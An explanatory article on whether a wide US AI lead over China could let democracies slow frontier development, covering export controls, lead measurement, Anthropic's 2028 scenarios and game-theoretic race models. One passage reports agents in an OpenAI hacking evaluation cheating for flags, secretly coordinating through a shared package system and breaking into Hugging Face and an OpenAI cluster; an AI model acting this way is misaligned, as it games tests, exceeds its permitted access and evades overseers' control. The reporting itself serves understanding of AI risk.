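# Keeping a Wide AI Lead as an Alternative to International Agreements

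## What it means to lead in AI, and why the choice arose

A handful of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and the American ones have been ahead since 2023. Many people in and around those companies now want to slow the work so that safety research can keep up. They disagree about how a country could do this without falling behind a rival. Some want the United States and its allies to first build and protect a wide lead over China, then use it to slow down or to set terms. Others expect any such lead to vanish within months and want the rival countries to agree on restraint.

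### Models, chips and how abilities spread

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a computer adjusts little by little during training on text, code and other data. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, and which models qualify changes quickly. GPT-4, which the American company OpenAI released in March 2023, ranked first for about a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite test score that the research group Epoch AI maintains. No later model has stayed first for nearly as long. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* gives a median stay in first place of about seven weeks, with 17 changes of leader since February 2024.

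Compute means the advanced chips and computing time used to train and run AI models. Analysts often measure it in H100 equivalents, named after a data-centre chip from the American firm Nvidia. A chip with twice the H100's computing power counts as two. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Google holds around 5 million H100 equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, and that five large American cloud companies, including Google, together hold over 70%.

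Export controls are government limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking machines to certain countries. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026), testimony to a US House committee, traces the current American controls on China to the first Trump administration and the Biden administration. The first Trump administration stopped the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from making chips for the Chinese firm Huawei, and kept the Dutch company ASML's most advanced chip-printing machines out of China. In October 2022 and again in 2023, the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced AI chips and the tools for making them.

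Such controls restrict hardware, but abilities can spread without it. One way is distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains a weaker model on the answers, so that the weaker model picks up some of the stronger one's abilities. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has attributed large distillation campaigns to several Chinese labs. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have documented similar campaigns, which ran through scattered networks of accounts that hid where the questions came from. Chan thinks distillation can improve a model only so far, and cites the Chinese labs' published research as evidence that they are also innovating themselves.

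Abilities also spread when developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, whereas the leading American labs mostly keep their weights private and sell access to their models.

### Capability, compute and adoption

"The AI lead" can mean quite different things. One is the capability lead, which is the time between the leader reaching a level of AI ability and the follower reaching the same level, usually measured in months. Someone who says that China is half a year behind is talking about this lead.

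The compute lead is one side's compute divided by the other's. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, puts it at about 9 to 1 in favour of the United States. Parrack puts a leading American lab's compute at only about 3.5 times that of a Chinese counterpart, so the size of the lead depends on whether one compares countries or companies. It also depends on whether one counts the chips a country's firms own or the chips they can use. Chan lists access to computing power overseas among the likely reasons Chinese labs have stayed close behind.

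A different country may lead in adoption, meaning how widely people and businesses use its AI. In April 2026 Chan told the committee that Chinese models had passed American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, and that Airbnb's customer service agent relied heavily on Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. American companies still earned far more from their models. Chan adds that Chinese policymakers care more about putting AI to work in factories, hospitals and government offices than about reaching human-level general intelligence first. Officials with that priority might not think China is far behind.

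The dispute over whether a lead allows a country to be more cautious is mostly about capability and compute. Adoption also matters because a country whose models the rest of the world already uses has bargaining power, even if its best model is some months old.

### Measuring a lead in months

If an American lab's model passes a score of 80 on a test in January and a Chinese lab's model passes 80 on the same test in August, the American capability lead at that level is seven months.

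Epoch AI repeats this kind of subtraction for every day on record. It takes the best Chinese model's score on that day, finds the last date on which the best American model scored no higher, and counts the time in between. (Scores within one point of each other count as equal.) The measured lead therefore grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model arrives, and can then fall by months overnight. In the toy case, suppose both countries' best models scored 70 before January, the American lab followed its 80 with a 90 in May, and the Chinese model that arrives in August scores 82. At the end of July, the best Chinese score is still 70. The best American score was last at that level just before January, so the lead is seven months. A day later, the best Chinese score is 82. The best American score was last at or below that level in May, so the lead is now three months and starts growing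 again.

Both figures are correct, but choosing a different date can make the lead look large or small. An average over many days is more reliable. For example, no Chinese model surpassed GPT-4 until May 2024, fourteen months after its release, but the average gap in Epoch AI's data, which run to December 2025, was seven months.

A lead can also be measured in points. In a separate comparison of open-weight and closed models since January 2026, Epoch AI found an average gap of 8 points on its index, or four months. How many points correspond to a month depends on how fast the leader is improving, and that speed has changed. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the length of task that models can reliably complete on their own used to double about every seven months and now doubles about every four. If that length doubles every *d* months, a lead of *L* months means that the leader's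 models can handle tasks 2^(*L*/*d*) times as long as the follower's. With a seven-month lead, those tasks were twice as long at the old rate and are about 3.4 times as long at the new one. The gap in ability can therefore grow even when the lead in months stays the same.

All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test, but labs hold stronger ones back. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported in July that GPT-5.6 Sol, a known OpenAI model, had taken part in a break-in with an unreleased model that the company described as "even more capable". OpenAI later attributed most of the activity to a research model that it had never intended to release and that no public index would have recorded. Public scores can therefore understate the American lead. Chinese labs can also hold models back, and nobody outside the labs knows how far apart the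 two sides' best unreleased models are.

### Why slowing down became a live question in 2026

Proposals to pause AI development go back at least to 2023. Two changes in 2026 gave the idea new force. The first was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. In this process, called recursive self-improvement, AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors, and progress accelerates. Some writers reserve the term for the end point, when a system designs and builds its successor without human help. In that stricter sense, Anthropic writes, "We are not there yet".

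In the looser sense, the process is well under way. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that went into Anthropic's codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025, and the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. Perhaps better evidence comes from a fixed test in which each new model must make a program that trains a small AI system run as fast as possible. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to make the program four times faster. Claude models averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025 and about a 52-fold speedup in April 2026.

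OpenAI's figures from September look similar. *Research acceleration* (2026) describes an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. The company's research organisation was by then using 3.1 working days of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) for every day of human labour. People still set the priorities, and over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed a human to step in at least once. Code written and hours worked are also inputs to research, and OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to rise by less than these numbers do, because the steps that are hard to automate become the bottleneck.

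The second development was a security incident. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models, with reduced safeguards, on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string, the "flag", as proof. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but those stuck on these tasks found that they could leave one another messages in a shared system for installing software. METR, an outside evaluation group, counted roughly 1,200 agents on this message board and roughly 700 in the attack on Hugging Face that grew out of it, according to its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Most of the agents already had their flags by cheating. They attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked, in the false belief that the scorer would check how they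 got the answer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they took full control of a Hugging Face server, obtained a limited amount of private data, and then gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters before the company's monitoring raised an alarm on July 19. No human had directed any of this, and OpenAI called it a "warning shot". METR's counts are approximate because the investigators had six days on the premises and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable.

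OpenAI then paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks. On September 6 its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote in *An Alien Mind* that no lab had solved alignment (getting an AI to try to do the right thing by human standards) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Two days later the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about human extinction. On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a slowdown. Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed it the same day, in whole or in outline, according to Mok (2026) in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*.

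They wanted what they called pacing, which means deliberately running frontier AI development below its maximum speed without stopping it. Parrack gives the example of capping the compute that labs spend on research while they continue to sell their existing AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, likewise says that pacing does not mean a halt to training. It is still unclear how anyone would tell whether a lab is pacing. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, ask whether the standard should concern what models can do, how labs allocate their computing power, or how they divide resources between current products and new systems. The choice matters because restricting work on some models can shift computing power to others. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models in August, the computing power assigned to them in the training work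 it analysed fell by 59% within a week, and experiments on other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power.

The obvious objection to all this was competition with China. Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House, believes a moratorium would make the US lose its competitive edge. Beijing gave no sign of wanting to slow down either. Leicht and Singer report that China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's appeal as "fearmongering", though Singer thinks this position could change once Chinese companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models.

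Simple arithmetic supports the objection. If two countries have been advancing at the same speed, seven months apart, and only the leader halves its pace for a year, the leader makes six months of progress while the follower makes twelve, which leaves a lead of one month. The leader has been spending its lead, which means slowing its own AI development and letting the gap shrink to gain time for safety work. A leader only four months ahead would have no lead left after eight months at half speed, while one two years ahead could keep to that pace for four years. If both countries halved their pace together, neither would gain on the other, however small the initial gap, provided each could trust the other to keep to the slower pace. If slowing down is wise, the question is whether a wide lead or an agreement with the rival makes it possible.

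## The case for a commanding lead held by democracies

Most early arguments for a wide lead were about who would hold power. Their proponents feared that an authoritarian state would build very powerful AI before the democracies did, or at the same time, and believed that whoever built it first could set terms for everyone else.

### The entente strategy

Dario Amodei's October 2024 essay about what could go right with AI, *Machines of Loving Grace*, was hopeful about health and poverty but much less so about politics. *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China* (Corr, 2025) quotes him as seeing no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy and peace. Autocrats can use AI too, and Amodei thought the internet had probably already helped them with propaganda and surveillance. He therefore thought democracies would have to secure the advantage deliberately.

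Amodei called his plan an "entente strategy", a name he took from a document that the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, was then preparing. It is unclear whether RAND published it. Admirers and critics of the strategy quote his essay instead.

A coalition of democracies would begin by securing its supply chain. The best chips depend on firms in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, so no single government controls the whole chain. The coalition would then build more capable models as fast as it could, while blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking machines. It would use this lead to gain military superiority, which Amodei called the stick. The carrot would be a share in the benefits of AI for a growing number of countries that supported the coalition. Amodei compared this to Atoms for Peace, the American programme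 of the 1950s that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. Eventually the remaining adversaries would be so isolated that they would do better to give up competing in return for the same benefits.

Amodei hoped that a commanding lead held by democracies could bring about an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Tegmark replies in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) that both sides would lose a race for such a lead, because neither knows how to control the AI it is trying to build.

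The plan uses export controls to reduce what an adversary can hope to gain by competing, and offers benefits to increase what it gains by giving in. Amodei allowed that the coalition's advantage might be temporary, and on this logic it only has to last until the deal is made. But the adversary must also believe that a coalition with overwhelming military power will keep sharing the benefits once nobody can force it to.

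Corr admires the plan but unintentionally shows why Beijing might refuse it. Corr's version is designed to end China's system of government. China would receive AI-enhanced goods and services only if it stopped its aggression towards Taiwan, Japan and India and in the South China Sea. AI would then break through Chinese censorship, so that citizens could learn about democracy and build a movement strong enough to win reforms.

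In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes a looser coalition of sovereign states. Its members would share chips and chipmaking machines and deny them to adversaries. They would also coordinate their safety rules and defend each other against hostile uses of AI. Countries that are not natural allies could join once they met the coalition's standards, and ideally the whole world would. One standard is rejecting AI-powered repression. To join, the Chinese government would therefore have to change how it governs, which is a much bigger step than promising to develop AI carefully.

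A related proposal, "Chips for Peace", puts safety first and does not aim for military superiority. In the version set out by LawAI, a legal research institute, member states would commit to regulating their own frontier AI and to sharing the benefits of safe systems, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out. They would use their advantage in chips to protect these commitments, with export controls on chips and cloud computing to keep non-members from undercutting them.

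### Two calls to race in 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a harder-edged argument four months before Amodei's essay, in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of his book-length *Situational Awareness*. He drew a comparison with the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition whose technology was some decades ahead destroyed much of Iraq's army and suffered few losses. He argued that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, might compress decades of military research into a few years, so a lead of a year or two could be as decisive as the coalition's.

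Aschenbrenner did not think the United States could count on such a lead. China might build power stations and data centres faster, and could steal algorithms and model weights from poorly guarded American labs, so he wanted far tighter security at the labs. He thought a treaty between closely matched rivals would be too fragile, because either side could break out of it and win quickly. He argued that the democracies should instead get well ahead and then use their position to enforce safety norms on everyone else. The lead would also give them some margin for safety work. He again cited nuclear power as a precedent, because the United States had offered other countries help with its peaceful uses in exchange for their agreement to a regime against the spread of weapons.

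In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, endorsed the AI race, but without most of this reasoning. Its annual report's top recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI at least as good as humans across all cognitive domains. The government would award multi-year contracts to AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Defense Department would give their supplies its highest priority rating. Unlike Amodei's plan, the recommendation included no offer to the losing side, and unlike Aschenbrenner's, it made no room for safety work.

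### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's policy paper *2028*, published in May 2026, gives the most detailed recent version of the argument. Anthropic expects transformative AI, something like a "country of geniuses in a data center", to arrive by 2028. It argues that the first country to have such systems will shape the rules for everyone.

Anthropic worries most about repression. Autocrats have always needed people to watch and punish other people, which has limited what they can do, and AI could remove that limit. Anthropic also expects new abilities to reach the battlefield within weeks, and expects a lead in AI to extend to semiconductors, biotechnology and materials, because AI speeds up research in all of them.

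Anthropic also argues that if Chinese labs are close behind, safety will suffer, because companies on both sides will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly and governments will hesitate to regulate. It notes that only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique (a way of phrasing requests to get around a model's safeguards), compared with 8% for American reference models.

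These figures suggest that Chinese labs take fewer precautions. They are weaker evidence that a close race causes carelessness, since the labs could differ for other reasons. American labs also compete with one another, and a wide lead over China would not affect that race.

According to Anthropic, American models were at least several months ahead in May 2026. It thinks Chinese labs have the talent to keep up but too little compute, and that they have stayed close by distilling American models and by using American chips, which they smuggle in or rent in foreign data centres. If the United States and its allies stopped both practices, it "may be possible to lock in a 12-24 month lead". Anthropic expects such a lead to grow by itself, because labs need compute to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms, and their best models increasingly help to build the next ones.

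A lead of that size would be very different from today's. The length of tasks that models can handle currently doubles every four months. At that pace, a leader's models could handle tasks eight times as long as the follower's with a 12-month lead, and 64 times as long with a 24-month lead.

Anthropic describes a continuing contest and dislikes the word "race" because it suggests a finish line. The contest has four fronts: intelligence (who builds the most capable models), domestic adoption, global distribution, and resilience (political stability while AI disrupts the economy). The paper mentions resilience but does not pursue it. The table below compares the paper's two scenarios on the other three fronts and on cybersecurity.

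| | Democracies have a commanding lead | China is neck and neck |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | American models are 12–24 months ahead and pulling away | Chinese models are a few months behind |
| Domestic adoption | Rapid American adoption drives record growth | China puts slightly weaker models to work faster, in its economy and its armed forces |
| Global distribution | American AI underpins the world economy, and Chinese firms compete only in a few autocracies | Huawei and Alibaba data centres spread, above all in poorer countries, running cheap models that are good enough |
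| Cybersecurity | Democracies repair their weak points, and their advantage deters attack | Chinese military hackers get into infrastructure in most countries |

Even in the favourable scenario, when American labs release a major advance in 2028, China has something similar by 2029 or 2030. Anthropic calls this delay "critical breathing room" for democracies to set rules and norms.

Anthropic calls intelligence the most important front, but concedes that a country with weaker models could come out ahead by adopting AI faster and selling it more cheaply. So by its own account, a lead of 12 to 24 months in the best models would not be enough.

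Anthropic asks for three policies. Governments should close the loopholes in export controls on chips and chipmaking tools, including the rental of chips abroad, and pay for enforcement. They should clarify in law that distillation attacks are illegal and help American labs share information about them. They should also promote American AI abroad, so that other countries do not become dependent on Chinese systems. The first two policies support each other, because distillation also takes some compute. Anthropic backs the chip policy with figures on Chinese production, including an estimate that Huawei will make 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

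None of the three policies involves slowing down. In January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called the idea of substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would carry on. He changed his mind in the summer, and the lead then became part of the argument for slowing down.

Anthropic wants talks with China about AI safety and claims they go best when the United States has a large advantage. It argues that a wide lead would give the United States leverage to draw China into cooperation on AI governance and trade. This is plausible, since a country with little hope of winning has more reason to settle. But Anthropic cites no negotiation in which this happened, and a country far ahead also has less reason to accept limits on itself.

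The newsletter ChinAI, in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, disputes seven of the paper's assumptions, beginning with its deadline. Anthropic says that the chance to lock in a lead may soon pass, and that people will probably look back on 2026 as the moment when American AI could break away. ChinAI questions whether the actions that decide the competition must all fall within two years, and notes that Amodei made a version of the two-scenario argument in January 2025. He then expected AI smarter than almost all humans in 2026 or 2027. Moving the date back by a year or so weakens the claim that everything depends on decisions made this year, though it does not refute the argument as a whole.

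Anthropic again urged tighter export controls in July, arguing that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through distillation, according to Seth (2026) in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*.

### Leading as an end in itself

The Trump administration wants the lead at least as much as Anthropic does, but it doesn't want to give up any of it. In early September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China pulled away in AI, "nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026).

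The day after Amodei's call for pacing, reporters at President Trump's golf resort in Ireland asked him whether the industry should slow down. Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, quote his answer that the United States was ahead and that he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins". Trump accepted that there could be guardrails, without naming any, but blamed the warnings on "negative forces" and suggested that winning would itself help with the risks. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, defended minimal regulation the same weekend, according to Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar (2026), in *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation*.

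Later that month Trump called for leaving AI "exactly where it is". Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, observes that this put him at odds even with Chinese leader Xi Jinping.

Amodei and the Trump administration agree that losing the AI race to China would be dangerous. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes Amodei endorsing Bessent's view that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger, and adding that China could use AI-driven drones to dominate democracies militarily. They disagree about whether to use a lead to slow down. Amodei would let American companies slow down by as much as their lead over China allows. Trump suggests that winning is what makes AI safe. If so, every month of slowing adds to the danger, however wide the lead.

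Trump's view makes sense if the main danger is AI in the wrong hands, but much less sense if developers can lose control of their own systems, as OpenAI did for a time in July. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), an article in the *Global Times*, opens with this point, under a heading to the effect that a winner cannot escape safety risks. A Chinese state newspaper has obvious reasons to discourage American competition, but the point does not depend on its motives.

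By October the administration had changed its position slightly. Bessent said that AI labs must take responsibility for their risks, and that the United States would propose that it and China set up a system to warn each other of AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*). Such a system would not limit how fast either country develops AI.

### What a lead would be good for

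Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot stop developing AI while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. A country without the best models may still lead in cyber defence, robotics or manufacturing. On this view, the lead that counts is a specific difference in what one side can do to the other. Bauschard asks whether a given advantage works outside a benchmark, can defeat the other side's countermeasures, and will last beyond the next model release. Drones also require minerals, factories, energy and trained soldiers, which a higher test score does not supply.

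Anthropic's four fronts give a partial answer, since they separate the best model from its use at home and abroad. Its best reply is the case of Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave to selected partners in April 2026. The model can find weaknesses in software and chain them into an attack without human help. Using it, Firefox's makers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone else could find the same weaknesses. This advantage meets most of Bauschard's tests because it is offensive, works on real software, and lasts at least until defenders get a similar model and repair their systems.

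The case is weaker for military power in general. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei imagines a nation with 100 million AI geniuses that assigns 10 million each to tasks such as strategy, weapons research and drone manufacture. He suggests that its advantage over a country three years behind could be like that of Second World War Marines over medieval swordsmen. The comparison assumes that intelligence limits military production. Where factories and raw materials are the limit, a three-year lead in models would matter less, and China is strong in manufacturing.

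Bauschard also finds a contradiction in Amodei's pacing essay, where Amodei warns that AI may escape human control when he writes about safety but treats it as an obedient weapon of the state when he writes about China. Amodei addresses this by arguing that a Chinese lead is bad either way, because Chinese projects would run the alignment risks that American companies are working to prevent, and if they escaped those risks they could dominate militarily. This argument depends on American companies preventing those risks, and Amodei himself reports that incidents similar to OpenAI's, though less severe, have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

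People may disagree about this strategy mainly because they differ on which danger is more likely. In a comment beneath *The Hopium Wars*, a reader guesses that Amodei thinks permanent authoritarianism, unless someone acts to prevent it, is considerably more likely than human extinction or loss of control, while many people in AI safety think the reverse. Someone who fears authoritarianism more will accept substantial risk from moving fast in order to stay ahead.

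### Power in the leader's hands

A strategy that gives one side overwhelming superiority also has to ensure that side can be trusted. Current Affairs objects that Amodei describes AI's terrible power and then works to give it to the American military under Trump, whom the magazine calls an imperialist. It also finds Amodei's division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies shockingly simplistic. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi supports Amodei on export controls but also objects to the adversarial framing.

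Amodei shares part of the worry. The Decoder reports that a central demand of his January essay was that democracies use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He ruled out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda. Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world* (2026) also quotes him calling AI companies "the next tier of risk". In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he recalls the East India Company, which took on many of the powers of a state, and concludes that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI.

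His remedies there are mostly legal. Courts or a review panel might hold an off switch for autonomous weapons, and police could not use such weapons at all. The government could no longer buy Americans' personal data from companies and analyse it in bulk. Anyone facing legal action by the government would have a right to AI at least as capable as the government's own. Companies would need more internal separation of powers. As one model, Amodei offers Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission.

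These proposals would restrain a powerful state if they became law and the state obeyed them. But Amodei notes that Congress can take several years to act, and Anthropic wants the commanding lead in place by 2028, so the state could gain that power well before any such law limits it.

A coalition might provide another check, because its members could restrain one another. But in Anthropic's favourable scenario, every frontier lab is in the United States. The allies' leverage would come mainly from the supply chain, such as Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese chip factories. Using it against the United States would also shrink the lead that the coalition exists to protect.

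### Who gains from talk of a race

Companies that warn of a race with China often stand to profit from the warning. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the idea of a race spread as technology companies won defence contracts, including up to $10 billion for the data-analysis company Palantir and a $249 million deal in 2022 for Scale, which prepares training data. The Decoder mentions critics who point to Anthropic's own $200 million Pentagon contract.

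Calls to slow down attract the same suspicion. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown could therefore suit Anthropic. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump and his allies have likewise dismissed the safety concerns as overblown or self-serving. An opinion piece in The Daily Wire accuses Anthropic of using real geopolitical risks to justify rules that only it could cope with. Amodei does want mandatory outside testing, but only for models above a compute threshold, which would spare small developers.

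Tarun Chhabra, testifying for Anthropic before a US Senate committee, said that in September 2025 it stopped serving companies anywhere in the world whose majority owners are based in China or other restricted regions. He said no other frontier lab had done this (Chhabra, 2025). A firm interested only in revenue would probably have kept those customers.

The policies that Anthropic asks of governments would, by contrast, require little sacrifice from the company. In the same testimony, Chhabra called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Tighter controls on both, along with action against distillation, would hold back some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors. The policies could still be right, but Anthropic's estimate that they would produce a lead of 12 to 24 months needs support from people who do not compete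 with Chinese labs.

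## The case that only a wide margin lets the leader slow down

Most arguments for a commanding lead concern what a country can do by staying ahead, but another is that the country can give up some of its lead to work on safety. On this view, a leader that is far enough ahead can do this and still finish first, whereas one with a rival close behind has to choose between being careful and winning. Someone who accepts this argument can support both export controls and a slowdown, because the controls give the leader time to slow down.

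### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of this argument. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Choosing a lower *s* therefore increases both a team's chance of winning and the risk of disaster if it wins.

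A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if the winning AI causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works. The number *e* measures enmity, from 0, where a team does not care who succeeds, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by a gap Δ, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety below *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's safety. Winning that way is worth just under *s* − Δ, the chance that its AI then works. Losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams, *s* is the chance that the leader's AI works, and 1 − *e* is what the second team gets if it does. The second team has no reason to overtake as long as *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader therefore chooses the highest safety that meets this condition, which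 is Δ/*e*, or 1 if the gap is larger than the enmity.

Capability and safety are measured on the same scale, so a capability gap of 1 means the leader is ahead by as much time as total safety would delay it. If that delay is ten months, the risk of disaster depends on the lead as follows.

| Leader's margin | Risk at enmity 1 | Risk at enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 80% | 60% |
| 4 months | 60% | 20% |
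| 5 months | 50% | 0% |
| 8 months | 20% | 0% |
| 10 months | 0% | 0% |

A leader facing a bitter rival takes every precaution only if its lead is at least as long as the time the precautions require. With a two-month lead, it accepts an 80% risk of disaster, even though it knows exactly how dangerous its AI is and would prefer to be careful.

However, the leader's caution depends on the gap divided by the enmity, so halving the enmity has the same effect as doubling the lead. A policy that doubled the lead from two months to four but raised enmity from 0.5 to 1 would leave the risk at 60%. Armstrong and colleagues suggested building trust, sharing technology, merging teams, and steering research towards approaches in which carelessness gains little. They did not recommend widening the gap.

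They also found that knowing teams' capabilities can raise the risk. Suppose two teams have enmity 1 and random capabilities between 0 and 1. If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, both choose a safety level of 0.5 and the risk is 50%. If each team knows both capabilities, the average risk rises to 67%. Teams become more careful when they learn they are far ahead but reckless when they learn their rival is close, and small gaps are more common than large ones in this set-up. With five teams that know one another's capabilities, the average risk is 83%.

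These results depend on several assumptions. Teams always give up speed for precautions, at a fixed rate. Each team chooses only once, so the follower cannot copy the leader's methods or react when the leader slows down. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out another assumption, that a disaster hurts every team equally. Enmity also cannot exceed 1, so no team considers a rival's victory worse than a disaster. The model therefore excludes anyone who would rather risk human extinction than live under a permanent autocracy.

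The model's most important assumption for policy is probably that only the first AI matters. In the model, if the winner's AI works, nobody has to worry about what the second team builds. But a rival seven months behind may have its own very powerful AI seven months later, possibly with few safeguards, so a careful leader also needs a plan for the rival's AI.

### Would a leader that could slow down do so?

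Later models let the leader and the follower behave differently. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose between pausing and racing towards superintelligence, where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The catastrophe can be much worse than losing the race. When the two states are nearly level and do not fear catastrophe enough, both race. When one is well ahead, it may pause because it will probably win anyway, while the other keeps racing in the hope of overtaking it.

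This supports the case for a wide margin, up to a point. The leader does slow down, but the state that keeps racing is the one taking fewer precautions, and it has some chance of winning. A wide gap is also unnecessary if both governments fear catastrophe enough, since each then prefers to pause whatever the other does. (Two of the seven co-authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.)

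*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models the choice over time. Two firms can change speed at any time, while safety research advances at its own steady pace. If the better model gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of disaster that would permanently end their profits. The leader can keep racing, or it can pause until safety research or the follower catches up.

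If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high enough, the leader gains by slowing for a while, even against a rival that never slows. At risk levels in between, the leader's decision depends on what it expects to happen once the follower catches up. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case in which the leader slows down, the follower catches up, and both then race. The leader's payoff is 0.3396 if it slows and 0.3448 if it races from the start, so it races. If it expected both firms to keep to a safe pace after the follower caught up, it would slow down. The leader also races if safety research has fallen too far behind, because it would lose too much by waiting for that research.

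In Fudenberg and Koh's model, being careful lets the rival catch up, and the leader's profits depend on how far ahead it is. A wider gap therefore makes the leader less willing to slow down, since a larger lead is worth more to keep. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues gives the opposite result because its leader can be careful and still take the whole prize.

A country that plans to use only part of its lead is closer to the first situation, and one that plans to use all of it is closer to the second. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about profit-seeking firms, but they think their results might also apply to the United States and China. If so, a country far enough ahead to slow down for a long time might also be the most reluctant to start.

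### Amodei's buffer

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called a substantial slowdown untenable but saw a path to "a slight moderation". Democracies would refuse to sell chips and chipmaking machines to autocracies, which would set the autocracies back by a few years. Democracies could "spend" that buffer on building AI more carefully, he argued, while still going fast enough to "comfortably beat" the autocracies. A common legal framework would deal with the race between companies inside the democracies.

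He thinks the buffer can last a few years at most, because he expects autocracies to make their own chips after that. He estimates that China is several years behind in producing the best chips in quantity, and thinks the critical period for building very powerful AI will very probably fall within those years. If that period came later, the buffer would already be gone.

Amodei does not estimate how much of the buffer democracies could use, but they could not use all of it and still win comfortably. For example, a country with a 24-month lead that insists on finishing 12 months ahead has only 12 months for extra care.

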